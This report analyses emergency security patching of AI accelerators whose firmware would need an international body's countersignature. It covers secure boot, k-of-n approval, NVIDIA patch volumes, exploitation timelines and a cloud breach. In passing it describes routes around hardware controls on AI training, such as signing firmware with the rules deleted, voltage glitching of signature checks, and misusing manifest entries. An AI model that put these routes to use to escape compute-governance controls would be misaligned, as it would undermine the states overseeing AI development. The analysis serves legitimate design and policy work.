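# Emergency security patching of AI accelerators under multilateral countersignature

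## Who signs accelerator firmware and what a countersignature would change

A countersigned accelerator is a proposed AI chip that would refuse new firmware unless both the company that designed the chip (the chipmaker) and an international oversight body had signed it. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in AI data centres or Google's TPUs. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on the chip or its circuit board. Supporters of the second signature, the countersignature, want states to be able to build rules into accelerators, such as a cap on the computation used to train one AI model. They also want some confidence that nobody will secretly remove those rules.

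Attackers sometimes exploit a security flaw in firmware before a fix exists. Today the chipmaker signs the fix and sends it out. If a countersignature were required, chips would reject the fix until the oversight body had also signed it, and they would stay open to attack in the meantime.

### What a chip checks when it starts

One accelerator runs several pieces of firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025, *Part II* of a series of reports on building rules into AI chips) cite an estimate that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small processor cores, probably for chip management, security and data handling. Some of those cores power a system processor that can reach everything on the GPU, including the memory controllers, so whoever writes that processor's firmware more or less controls the chip.

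The driver is separate code that runs on the host computer and operates the accelerator. The chip usually does not check the driver's signature, and a data-centre operator can modify or replace the driver. So a countersignature would restrict changes to the firmware but not to the driver.

Secure boot, which relies on digital signatures, stops the operator from replacing the firmware too. The chipmaker uses a private key to sign a hash of the firmware, a short value that changes if any bit of the code changes. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the private key can produce it. At the factory, the manufacturer burns a hash of the right public keys into fuses on the chip, which nobody can reset. When the chip powers on, it first runs a small program from read-only memory, which checks the firmware's signature before letting any other code run.

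Accelerator designs are mostly proprietary, so the easiest place to follow the check is an open one. The boot specification of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a security block that designers can build into data-centre chips, sets it out in full. (CHIPS Alliance is a consortium for open-source chip design.) In outline, the boot program does this:

1. It reads the front part of the firmware package, which carries public keys and signatures. It hashes the chipmaker's list of keys and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If the two differ, the check fails.
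2. It confirms that the key in use is on that list and that no fuse has revoked it. The list has room for four keys of the ordinary elliptic-curve kind, and a burnt revocation fuse disables one of them for good.
3. It makes a similar comparison for the keys of the device's owner, whose part in this comes up below.
4. It hashes the package's header and verifies the chipmaker's signature on it, then the owner's. Each of them signs twice, once with an elliptic-curve key and once with a key of a type meant to withstand quantum computers.
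5. It checks the table of contents against a hash in the header, and each piece of firmware against a hash in the table of contents. The header is the only part that anyone signs, but through this chain it vouches for everything else.
6. It compares the package's security version number with a minimum stored in fuses, and rejects anything lower.

The version check exists because old firmware keeps its valid signature. Without a minimum version, an attacker could reinstall last year's firmware and bring back its security hole. But once the minimum has gone up, nobody can return to the older version if the new one turns out to be broken.

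If a package fails the check during a live update, a Caliptra chip goes back to the firmware it was already running. That is sensible engineering, but it means that if an urgent fix lacks a required signature, the chip keeps running the flawed firmware.

Commercial accelerators work in broadly the same way, with one signer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes Nvidia's H100 as having keys fused in at manufacture and a secure boot that verifies signed firmware. Petrie and Aarne describe the usual physical attack on secure boot, in which someone swaps the firmware and then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that the check wrongly passes. Designers have defences, such as running the critical step several times and comparing the results. Extra signers would not help against this attack, because it bypasses the signature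 check.

### Why anyone wants a second signer

Secure boot verifies that the chipmaker approved the code, but it does not check what the code does. That is usually enough for ordinary customers, who trust the chipmaker or at least have no choice. It is not enough when the chip enforces rules that rival states rely on.

The series by Petrie and Aarne describes such a chip. They call the system a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A "guarantee processor" beside or inside the accelerator checks the accelerator's computations against a set of rules, and a sealed enclosure protects both from physical tampering. Because AI methods change quickly, the rules must be changeable after the chips ship, so the guarantee processor has to accept updates.

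The update route is therefore a way around every other protection, because someone who can sign a version of the firmware with the rules deleted doesn't need to cut open the enclosure. A dishonest chipmaker could do this, but so could a government that ordered the company to sign, or a thief who stole the key.

The states that would buy the chips worry about the opposite abuse, in which a lone signer could add a hidden channel that reports on the user or a rule that slows the chips down. In *Part III* of the same series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) give the example of a rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly by one state. They also cite the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. A foreign buyer might be similarly suspicious of firmware that only an American company has approved.

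Their design goal is therefore that the guarantee processor should accept an update if and only if enough parties from a list fixed in advance have authorised it. A signature shows that a party agreed to the update, but the party may not have read the code, so the protection is only as good as the review each party does before signing.

### Counting the signatures

Here, an approver is a state or bloc that holds one of the oversight body's keys, and the quorum is the number of approvers who must sign. Petrie and Aarne write the check as short pseudocode for "k of n" approval, in which any k of the n authorised signers suffice.

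The function takes four inputs: the firmware file, a list of signatures labelled with their signers' names, a table of authorised signers with their public keys, and the required number of signers, k. It hashes the firmware file and creates an empty set for the names of signers whose signatures are valid. It then checks the signatures one at a time. It skips a signature if the signer's name is missing from the table or already in the set, so a signer who signs three times still counts once. For each remaining signature, it looks up the signer's public key, verifies the signature against the hash, and adds the name to the set if the signature is valid. As soon as the set holds k names, the function returns "true" and the update may go ahead. If the list runs out first, it returns "false".

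The scheme is simple, which is a virtue in security code, but it requires all k approvers to sign the hash of the same file. If the chipmaker corrects even one byte after three approvers have signed, those three signatures are invalid for the new file, and all k approvers must sign it.

The chipmaker also has no special role in the function and could be one of the n signers or absent. For a true countersignature, the designer would keep the ordinary secure-boot check for the chipmaker's signature and also run this function, with only the approvers in the table.

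Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change the list of signers or the rule for counting them. This is useful if a state joins or a key leaks, but it also means that five approvers out of seven could sign an update that sets k to one, after which a single approval would be enough for any update. An approver that reviews nothing else in an update should probably review changes to the list or the rule.

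The function treats every update alike, but in the surrounding text Petrie and Aarne suggest that a change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a change to a setting within an agreed range might need a smaller majority. Their examples don't include an urgent security fix.

*Part III* starts from a stricter rule: every approver signs every update, and any of them can therefore veto one. In terms of the pseudocode this is just the case where k equals n. The approvers would be few, mostly major states or blocs, and their public keys would go into the guarantee processor while the factory assembles the device. Smaller states could share a key as one collective approver. (Updates would also expire after a set time, such as three months, so that owners could not sit on an old version forever.)

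Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimity because a majority could otherwise use its votes against a minority. With seven equal votes (n) and a quorum of five (k), five states can pass a rule aimed at a sixth. To block it alone, a state would need n − k + 1 votes, or three in this case. (They write n − k, which is one vote short.) They expect any major state to see this and bargain for a veto in practice, whatever the formal rule. They acknowledge that some states may want a supermajority to be able to overrule a single power, and might accept the risk if they cannot tell in advance who will be outvoted.

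They also acknowledge the drawbacks. A new rule passes only if the approver least worried about the risk agrees to it, and each added approver makes agreement slower.

The argument so far is about rules, and *Part III* even defines firmware updates as rule changes. For a new limit on training, everyone may well want a slow, unanimous process. But a patch for a memory bug changes no rule, and the basic scheme still requires the same signatures for it. Aarne and Petrie expect bugs, and suggest that the earliest firmware versions should expire after about a month so that fixes reach every device. That deals with owners who are slow to install a signed fix, but not with delays in getting a fix signed.

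### Chips that can already check two signatures

Checking a second signature is the easy part, since Caliptra already checks two. Aarne and Petrie name it as one of the open projects that a flexHEG design might build on. The main Caliptra specification, from CHIPS Alliance, covers data-centre GPUs among other devices and requires both the vendor (here called the chipmaker) and the owner to sign firmware. The chipmaker vouches that the code is genuine, and the owner, typically a cloud company, ensures that only updates it has authorised run on its machines.

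On paper, the chip requires both the chipmaker's and the owner's signatures, but restricting it to a particular owner key is optional. The firmware package carries the owner's public key, and Caliptra reads it from there at start-up. Without that restriction, anyone with a package signed by the chipmaker could substitute their own key, sign with it, and pass the check.

To prevent this, the designer of the surrounding chip may add a bank of fuses that stores a hash of the real owner's key. If the chip passes that hash to Caliptra, Caliptra rejects firmware not signed with the matching key. Otherwise, the owner's signature blocks nobody, although Caliptra still includes the owner key's hash in a certificate that outsiders can inspect. The chip's designer therefore decides whether the second signature can be binding. An oversight body could hardly leave that choice to the designer, which is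 presumably why *Part III* has the approvers' keys installed at the factory.

The two signatures cover only the firmware of Caliptra, the chip's security block. In one of its two operating modes, Caliptra also authorises the firmware for the rest of the chip. In the other, it only records what the rest of the chip has loaded. The rest of the accelerator's firmware is therefore not necessarily covered by two signatures.

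An owner is a rather poor stand-in for an international body. The owner, usually a single organisation, signs for its own machines and has every reason to want a fix installed immediately if attackers are exploiting the flaw. An oversight body would sign for everybody's machines, including those of a state that one of its members regards as a rival. An owner can also sell the chip, and the design allows for a new owner. The oversight body's key would have to remain in place through every sale, because its purpose is to restrain whoever owns the chip.

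Caliptra also has room for only one owner. The owner's record can list several keys, but this is so that a new key can replace an old one, and the boot program does not count how many keys have signed. Changing that would require new code in read-only memory, so only newly made chips would benefit. Alternatively, the approvers could combine their keys off the chip to produce one ordinary signature, but the chip could not verify how many had taken part.

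### Where the idea stands

Outside the flexHEG reports, firmware signing gets little attention. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It identifies firmware updates as a weakness because the owners of chips in unknown places could decline to install them. The draft's article on monitoring chip use allows for inspectors, cameras, power measurements and on-chip mechanisms, including one to switch chips off remotely, but doesn't specify who would sign the code for such a mechanism.

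A countersigning body might resemble the institutions in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. If that council held the second key, both countries would at first have to approve each countersignature. The draft also includes an emergency power. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change limits on training, chip cluster size and research, but not firmware. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

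Ansari's April 2026 survey sorts 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI by how close they are to use. None of them concerns who signs firmware updates, even though the flexHEG design appears under several headings. The closest is a scheme in which several parties must cryptographically approve a large training run before it starts. Ansari rates it speculative, the lowest of four grades, and says nobody has built a prototype. The open problems Ansari lists would apply almost unchanged to firmware: how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, how much delay the approvals add, and what happens when a signatory does not respond. An unresponsive signatory would be a much more serious problem when attackers are exploiting a flaw than when a training run is waiting to start.

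As of December 2026, there is no known oversight body of this kind and no known accelerator that requires such a body's signature. Scher and colleagues wrote in their November 2025 draft that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

### What each extra signature costs

To illustrate the conflict with invented numbers, suppose the chipmaker has a good fix ready and each approver independently has a 90% chance of reviewing and signing it within a day.

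| Who must sign | Keys needed to push through a bad update | Approvers who can be absent | Chance that a good fix has every signature within a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaker alone | 1 | none involved | no wait |
| Chipmaker and 3 of 5 approvers | 4 | 2 | 99% |
| Chipmaker and 4 of 5 approvers | 5 | 1 | 92% |
| Chipmaker and all 5 approvers | 6 | 0 | 59% |
| Chipmaker and all 10 approvers | 11 | 0 | 35% |

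The 90% is arbitrary, and real approvers would not be independent. A public holiday or a diplomatic quarrel could delay several of them at once, which would make the 3-of-5 result much worse. Spare approvers help with speed, since collecting three signatures from five approvers is usually faster than collecting them from only three, but they also give a thief more keys to choose from. Each additional signature that a chip requires makes a bad update harder to push through, but it also delays good updates.

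## How often fixes are released and how quickly flaws are attacked

An approver that promises to review urgent fixes within a day needs to know how many to expect in a year and how soon attackers are likely to exploit the flaws. The best public record of fixes comes from NVIDIA, which designs most of the accelerators in AI data centres. When it fixes security flaws in a product, it publishes a bulletin listing them. Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

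### NVIDIA's driver bulletins in 2026

Between January and early December 2026, NVIDIA published at least four bulletins on its GPU driver.

| Date | Flaws (CVEs) | Affected software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 or 28 January | at least 3 | Graphics and audio drivers |
| 19 May | 14 or 15 | Windows and Linux drivers, software for sharing a GPU |
| 30 September | 114 | 98 in the driver package, 16 in software for sharing a GPU |
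| 7 December | 1 | Linux driver |

Entries are uncertain where the records disagree. A German government advisory in the vulnerability database GCVE dates the January bulletin to the 27th, while an online copy, *Security Bulletin* (2026), gives the 28th. Dell's *DSA-2026-015* (2026) names three of the January CVEs, but Dell wrote that notice for owners of its PCs, so it may leave out flaws that matter only on servers. For May, TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* lists 14 flaws and Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) lists 15.

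September's batch of flaws would worry a reviewer most. NVIDIA rated 63 of the 98 driver flaws high severity and 35 medium, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). The other 16 flaws were in vGPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one GPU. One of these, in the Linux vGPU manager, was the most severe in the batch, scoring 9.9 out of 10, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026).

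Suppose a reviewer needs two hours to understand each fix. The September bulletin alone would take 228 hours, or nearly six working weeks, and each approver that wants its own opinion would have to repeat the work. A large team could finish in a few days, but somebody would also have to pay for that team in months when it has only one flaw to review.

The number of reported CVEs is also rising quickly. The tracking site stack.watch counted 418 across all NVIDIA products in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 174 in all of 2025 and 34 in 2024. The earlier totals are probably too low, since stack.watch counts only 28 for all of 2023, while NVIDIA's own list has 20 in six bulletins from April to June of that year. Some of the growth may therefore come from better record-keeping.

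Other companies have had a similar year, though. By the end of November, the page for Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026) carried headlines about 655 patches from Oracle in one release and nearly 800 flaws in a Dell network operating system. Part of the reason is probably that researchers now use AI models to search code for flaws, but the CVE counts don't show how each flaw was found.

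### How many of the flaws are in firmware

Most of these fixes would never reach the oversight body, because the chip does not check the software they repair. The 50 newest NVIDIA flaws on stack.watch's list, from 13 October to 17 November, are all in software that runs on the host. Thirteen are in OpenShell, a sandboxing tool, and eight are in Slurm, which schedules jobs on computing clusters. None of the descriptions mentions accelerator firmware.

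Security NEXT reports that the 98 flaws in September's driver package were in several places, including the firmware and the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system's kernel, but it gives no separate count for firmware. December's single flaw was in the Linux kernel driver, so the repair itself needed no firmware change.

But the two are hard to separate in practice. NVIDIA ships the firmware for the GPU's system processor inside the driver package, and the driver loads it into the GPU, which checks the signature. NVIDIA tells users of its open-source Linux driver to take both parts from the same release. If a chip required a countersignature on that firmware, a driver fix might have to wait for the countersignature even though the flaw was entirely on the host. A chipmaker could avoid this by letting a new driver work with older firmware, but it would have to keep the interface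 between them stable.

The GPU's own firmware is only part of what an AI server runs. NVIDIA sells complete servers under the name DGX, and GPU boards called HGX that other companies build into servers. The vulnerability database Vulners lists a bulletin of 2 September 2025 for two pieces of firmware on these systems: the VBIOS, which a GPU needs to start up, and the firmware of LS10, a switch chip that connects the GPUs to each other. The severity score was 4.2, compared with 8.8 for the worst driver flaw in May 2026. One bulletin is too little evidence to conclude that firmware flaws are usually mild.

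A second bulletin that month, Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025), covered the management controllers of the same systems. A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server's main board that lets an administrator restart or repair the machine remotely. The HMC does a similar job for the GPU board. These controllers can often install firmware on other components, so an attacker who takes over one is well placed to tamper with the rest.

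Networking equipment also needs its own security fixes. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA fixed flaws that month in switch software for its GB300 systems, including one in how the switch authenticates administrators. On 24 November, NVIDIA fixed ten flaws in products built around its Jetson and IGX modules, which run AI in robots and industrial machines. Security NEXT lists one as critical, with a score of 9.8. Rules on data-centre training would have little reason to cover a robot's computer, so a treaty could reduce the number of patches that need countersigning by defining "accelerator" narrowly.

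AMD's Instinct accelerators, like NVIDIA's, run signed firmware, and AMD publishes security bulletins on its own schedule. A body that covered both companies would have to learn two sets of source code and might have to handle emergencies from both in the same week.

### From bulletins to signing requests

Fixes need more signatures than the number of bulletins suggests, because NVIDIA maintains several versions of its driver at once. Users of each version line, or branch, can get security fixes without accepting new features. OSG (2026), an American research-computing network, listed R535, R580 and R595 as the Linux branches affected by the May flaws. *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* (Schock, 2026) lists fixes for December's flaw in R580, R595 and R620, with a different R620 version for data-centre cards.

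In October 2025, NVIDIA released three Windows drivers, three Linux drivers and three versions of its vGPU software to fix one set of flaws, according to heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*. If the firmware differs between branches, an approver has to sign each version, but a reviewer who understands the fix in one version can check the others faster.

Driver branches also change while reviews are under way. The September fixes included Linux driver 615.71.09. Linuxiac's *NVIDIA 615.78.08 Linux Driver Brings Vulkan Latency, Wayland Fixes* (2026) reports that a new release on the same branch followed a week later, on 7 October, with fixes for display and game problems. Countersigners who took three weeks to review the September driver would have signed a version that NVIDIA had already replaced. NVIDIA then opened the R620 branch on 4 November (Linuxiac, *NVIDIA 620.70.06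 Kicks Off New R620 Linux Driver Series*, 2026).

Old chips also need fixes. NVIDIA no longer gives its Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs ordinary driver updates, but TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026) reports that it plans security fixes for them through 2028. Many data centres bought an accelerator from the Volta generation, which dates from 2017. An oversight body would probably have to keep reviewers who understand decade-old chips.

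No chipmaker publishes the number of firmware files it signs, so any annual total is a rough estimate. The estimate below assumes four security releases of the driver a year, three to five branches, and one firmware file per branch. The notices above each list three branches, so five leaves a margin. NVIDIA splits the firmware by GPU generation, which would raise the total. The estimate also assumes that four pieces of board firmware (the VBIOS, the switch, the HMC and the BMC) each need two security fixes a year.

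| What would need a countersignature | Calculation | Requests a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only driver releases that repair a firmware flaw | 1 to 3 releases × 3 to 5 branches | 3 to 15 |
| Firmware in every security release of the driver | 4 releases × 3 to 5 branches | 12 to 20 |
| The same, plus fixes to board firmware | add 2 × 4 | 20 to 28 |
| Firmware in monthly driver releases of every kind, plus board firmware | 12 months × 3 to 5 branches, add 8 | 44 to 68 |

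The first row has a range of one to three releases because the September release repaired firmware, the December release did not, and it is unclear from the short accounts of the January and May releases whether they did.

Even the highest figure is only about one request a week for NVIDIA, which a permanent staff could handle. But the requests would come in clusters, with up to five files on the same day, and in a month like September they would cover about a hundred flaws. An oversight body could plan for some of this clustering, because NVIDIA published all its bulletins from 13 October to 24 November on Tuesdays. But the two most recent driver bulletins came out on a Wednesday and a Monday.

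### How long attackers wait

Attackers never exploit most published flaws, so studies of how quickly they attack cover the ones they did exploit. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, examined 138 such flaws disclosed in 2023. Attackers exploited 97 of them before a patch existed. Of the other 41, they exploited 5 within a day of the patch, 12 within a week and more than half within a month.

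The security company VulnCheck has more recent figures. In the first half of 2025, attacks on 32% of the flaws it newly recorded as exploited had begun by the day the CVE was published, up from about 24% in 2024. VulnCheck measures from the CVE's publication instead of the patch and tracks a wider range of products, so its 32% does not contradict Mandiant's 70%.

For the flaws attacked before a patch existed, each day of review gives known attackers another day to exploit them. For the others, review gives attackers no extra time if it finishes while the flaw is still secret. If the flaw is already public, a one-week review would have been too slow for 12 of Mandiant's 41 cases, even without counting installation time.

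Chipmakers often have a fix ready before they announce the flaw. The January fixes reached some Dell laptops on 12 January, about two weeks before NVIDIA's bulletin. For the May flaws, the repaired Windows driver dated from 28 April, three weeks before the bulletin, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users*. Approvers could use a similar period for planned fixes, provided that nobody leaks the flaw first. They would have no such period when the first sign of a flaw is an attack. In autumn 2026, for example, Security NEXT reported attacks on a flaw in the email-security product FortiMail while its maker was still preparing a fix.

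AI is likely to shorten the interval further. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), Ullah and colleagues gave a team of AI agents 841 published CVEs. The agents rebuilt the vulnerable software and produced working exploits for 428 of them, at an average cost of $2.77 each. The flaws were in ordinary software that the agents could download and run, which is much easier to attack than firmware on an expensive chip whose design is secret. But the agents of 2025 were far weaker than those of late 2026, and reviewers would be unwise to count on several weeks without attacks after a flaw is published.

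Urgent fixes are sometimes wrong. In November 2026, the web-publishing software Drupal needed a second update because the first had left some sites vulnerable, Security NEXT reported. Under a countersignature requirement, the second fix would need its own set of signatures, when the flaw was already widely known.

Attackers favour products that they can reach over the internet. Unlike most of the flaws in these statistics, most GPU driver flaws are "local", meaning that the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. Cybersecurity Help gave all 15 of the May flaws its lowest severity rating, apparently for this reason, but NVIDIA scored the worst of them at 8.8.

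Both ratings are defensible, because the danger depends on who uses the machine. A local flaw poses little danger to a researcher whose workstation runs only trusted programs, but it poses more to a cloud company that sells local access to strangers. If an emergency procedure applied only to flaws above a fixed severity score, the approvers could waste time on the researcher's problem or miss the cloud company's, depending on whose score they used.

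### How long installation takes

A signed fix protects a chip only once the operator has installed it. Cloud companies rarely publish how long that takes, so the best public dates come from companies further down the supply chain. Dell released drivers with January's fixes for different PC models between 12 January, before NVIDIA's bulletin, and 26 March. Owners of the last models waited 57 days after the bulletin for Dell's version of a fix that NVIDIA had already finished.

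Much of the delay is testing. Dassault Systèmes, which makes engineering design software, certifies particular NVIDIA drivers for use with its products. It announced that the January fix was certified on 10 February, about two weeks after the bulletin, in its notice *January 2026* (2026). Its notice for the fixes that NVIDIA published in July 2025, *July 2025 NVIDIA Software Driver Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), is dated 3 September, at least 34 days later. These examples involve workstations and virtual desktops, and a cloud company with its own engineers may well be quicker.

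AI clusters are harder to patch than workstations because their jobs can run for days or weeks on hundreds of machines at once. As Schock points out, a new Linux driver takes effect only after the system reloads it. Every program using the GPU has to stop first. Updating board firmware often requires a full server restart. Operators therefore "drain" a machine by giving it no new jobs and waiting for the current ones to finish or save their progress.

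OSG took this into account in its notice on the May flaws. It rated them high but told its sites to update when operationally feasible, and warned that they might have to restart jobs or machines. That is reasonable advice for an ordinary month's flaws, but it also means that site operators may treat a fix as less urgent than the reviewers who signed it overnight did.

Draining servers limits how fast a fix can be installed, even in an emergency. Suppose an operator can spare 5% of a cluster's servers at a time. If each batch takes a day to drain, update and test, the whole cluster takes 20 days. Cutting the countersignature from three days to one would reduce the total from 23 days to 21, while halving the batch time would save ten days. The faster countersignature would still get the fix to the first servers two days sooner, which could matter a great deal if the operator began with those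 most open to attack.

Some owners hear about a fix late or aren't sure they need it. In a thread called *Security Bulletin* on NVIDIA's forum, the owner of a DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer, was surprised not to have seen a flaw from May mentioned on the forum. The reply was that NVIDIA does not automatically repost bulletins there.

In another post, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a supplier with GPU servers in a financial company's network with no outside connection asked whether the May fix was mandatory, given that an attacker would need local access. Dell had sent the supplier to NVIDIA, but the supplier had no support contract with NVIDIA. If an oversight body set deadlines for installing fixes, somebody would have to answer the same question for thousands of such owners.

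### The breach at NHN Cloud

On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud companies, disclosed that an attacker had used a flaw in NVIDIA's GPU driver to break into its data centre in Gwangju, the country's National AI Data Center. The site has operated since October 2023 and serves about 200 institutions and companies, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026). NHN Cloud had added NVIDIA's B300 GPUs in August.

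The company recorded the first attempt at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. The attacker got into a container, a package that isolates one application from others on the same machine. All containers on a machine share its operating system, and a container that uses a GPU has to communicate with the machine's GPU driver. A flaw in that driver can therefore let an attacker escape the container.

From there the attacker reached some of the hypervisors, the software that keeps different customers' virtual machines apart. NHN Cloud found malware on those hypervisors and signs that some customers' virtual machines had communicated with outside addresses. As of 7 December, it had not confirmed any leak of personal data.

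According to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), NHN Cloud blocked the attacker's addresses, isolated the machines involved in the attack and revoked access rights that it believed had leaked. It also switched off the programming interface of a management tool that the attacker had compromised. The company reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency and began notifying affected customers. It restored access to its programming interfaces in all regions at 9 a.m. on 7 December.

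(Two days before the disclosure, another of its regions had suffered a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic. NHN Cloud has not linked the two.)

NHN Cloud did not say which flaw the attacker had used. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* noted on 7 December that the company had named no driver version or CVE, and ThreatRoundup still listed the flaw as undisclosed a day later. ThreatRoundup suggested five of the September CVEs as candidates but said that nobody knew whether they were involved. In its headline, the Polish news site Spider's Web's *Wielki włam hakerów do państwowego centrum. Tak się kończy brak aktualizacji sterowników* (2026) blames the breach on a failure to update drivers. That may turn out to be right, but NHN Cloud's disclosure did not establish it.

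If NVIDIA fixed the flaw on 30 September, NHN Cloud had 60 days to install the new driver before the first attempt. A week-long countersignature would have left it 53. The main cause of the breach would then be slow installation, and a faster signature would have done almost nothing to prevent it. The lesson for an oversight body would be to focus on getting signed fixes installed, for example by using the expiry dates that Aarne and Petrie suggest for early firmware.

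The margin would be much smaller if the flaw became public in November. Schock mentions two flaws from that month, NvRoot and ForgePtr, which researchers found in NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers. Nobody has connected them to the breach either. But for any flaw that became public in November, NHN Cloud had at most four weeks before the first attempt, and a one-week review after publication would have used at least a quarter of that. An operator that needs 20 days to update a cluster would have had almost no time to spare.

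The third possibility is that the flaw was new. In that case, there was no fix to sign on 29 November, and even the fastest approval procedure could not have kept the attacker out. Fast approval would have mattered afterwards, for every other cloud company running the same driver. NVIDIA published its December bulletin one day after NHN Cloud's disclosure and eight days after the first attempt. The flaw in that bulletin, CVE-2026-65152, lets a local user without administrator rights change memory that is shared with the host and should be read-only, which sounds like something an attacker in a container could use.

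The timing may well be a coincidence. NVIDIA credits Eric Daniels, an engineer at the GPU cloud company Modal, with discovering the flaw, and Schock found no information on whether anyone had exploited it. If this was the flaw used in Gwangju, other operators were exposed for eight days before they could install a fix, and a three-day countersignature on matching firmware would have extended their exposure to eleven days.

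## Deciding which fixes need a countersignature

The cheapest way to avoid waiting for countersignatures is to require fewer of them. That is safe only if the exempted fixes cannot affect the rules built into the chip. An oversight body could sort fixes with four questions:

1. Does the chip check a signature on the software that changes? If not, the fix needs no chip signature, and operators can install it as soon as it is out.
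2. Does the signed file contain the rules, or the code that loads, checks or updates them? If so, the fix needs a countersignature.
3. Could a malicious version of the file interfere with the rules from outside? If so, or if nobody has shown that it couldn't, the fix needs a countersignature.
4. Does the file pass both of those tests? Then the chipmaker's signature is enough.

Question 3 concerns a malicious version of the file because the chip cannot distinguish an update that repairs a memory bug from one that deletes a training limit. If the chip accepts one release of a file on the chipmaker's signature alone, it will accept every later release of that file the same way. The oversight body therefore has to decide file by file which updates need a countersignature, preferably before the chip goes on sale, rather than fix by fix during an emergency.

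### Fixes and stopgaps that need no chip signature

Most NVIDIA fixes would stop at question 1, as long as each new driver also works with GPU firmware the approvers have already signed. NVIDIA would have to test every security release against that older firmware.

A driver update can also block some attacks on a firmware flaw until the firmware is patched. If attackers trigger the flaw with a particular command, the chipmaker can release a driver that blocks that command. This stops a customer in a container, who has to go through the driver, but not someone who controls the host and can reinstall the old driver. The new driver also reveals the dangerous command to anyone who compares it with the old one.

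Operators can act before a fix exists by turning off the feature that contains the flaw. In 2018, researchers showed that one program could spy on another through a GPU's performance counters, which record how busy different parts of the chip are. NVIDIA responded by letting administrators deny ordinary users access to the counters. Where they did, engineers without administrator rights could no longer use the counters to find out why a program was slow.

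Some features can be disabled only by installing new firmware, which also needs signing. Chipmakers could avoid this by building off switches into the firmware before the approvers countersign it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changes within an agreed range might need fewer approvals, which would suit such switches. But the approvers would have to check the list of switches carefully. Turning off performance counters would be a mistake if the training limit depended on them, and a state that fears remote throttling would not want a foreign company to be able to disable the links between its chips.

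Ending sharing between customers costs more. Suppose a cloud company divides each of 200 GPUs among four customers. If every customer must have a whole GPU, the company has to find 600 more GPUs or turn away 600 of its 800 customers. A customer with a machine to itself could still attack the firmware and leave malicious code running when the next customer arrives, so the operator would also have to restart and check the machine between rentals.

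The disruption from isolating a host depends on which connections the operator cuts. Moving a server's management controller to a private network causes little disruption, because only administrators use it. Cutting a machine's outside connections stops customers from reaching their data or serving their own users. Disconnecting it from its neighbours stops any training job that runs across them, so an operator would probably do that only to machines it believed attackers had reached, as NHN Cloud did in December.

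All these measures depend on the operator wanting to keep attackers out, so they are useless if the flaw lets the operator itself escape the training limit. A fix for such a flaw would often change the rule-enforcing code and need a countersignature anyway, but the approvers would have their own reason to approve it quickly.

### Splitting firmware into separately signed images

For the chipmaker's signature alone to be enough for some firmware, the chip must check different files against different sets of signatures. Caliptra, the open-source security block, already partly supports this. In the mode where it authorises firmware for the rest of the chip, it relies on a signed list, which CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* describes. The list can cover up to 127 firmware files, or images. Each entry records the image's hash, the component it belongs to and the memory address where it should load.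 Caliptra normally hashes the image and compares the result with the hash in the entry.

In Caliptra, the owner signs a single list of hashes covering all the images, and so does the chipmaker if a flag in the manifest requires it. Changing one image changes its hash, so the new list has to be signed. An oversight body that took the owner's place would have to sign again for every routine fix. Its reviewers would at least have less to read, because if 39 of 40 hashes match the last approved list, only one image has changed.

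A designer who wanted real exemptions could use two lists. The approvers would countersign a list of the images that matter to the rules, and the chipmaker alone would sign a list of the others. To repair an exempt image, the chipmaker would issue a new version of its own list without changing the countersigned one.

Caliptra's manifest format would cause two problems here. Each entry includes a load address, so a chipmaker free to write its own entries might load an exempt image over a countersigned one. To prevent this, the countersigned list would have to reserve the addresses and components that matter. The manifest also has a single version number, which is used to block old releases. If both lists shared one minimum version, raising it after a routine fix would make chips reject the countersigned list until the approvers signed it again, so each list needs its own minimum version.

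An entry can also carry a flag that makes Caliptra skip the hash check for that image. Approvers who set the flag would not need to approve later versions of the image, but Caliptra would accept any file in its place. Some other part of the chip would then have to check the chipmaker's signature.

The flexHEG design allows for this kind of sorting in principle. Petrie and Aarne write that different types of update could need different quorums, approval from different parties, or other conditions, but they do not divide the firmware into classes. A designer would need to add a table that lists the signers and quorum for each image, and to protect that table with the strictest quorum.

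### Why an exempt image might still switch off the rules

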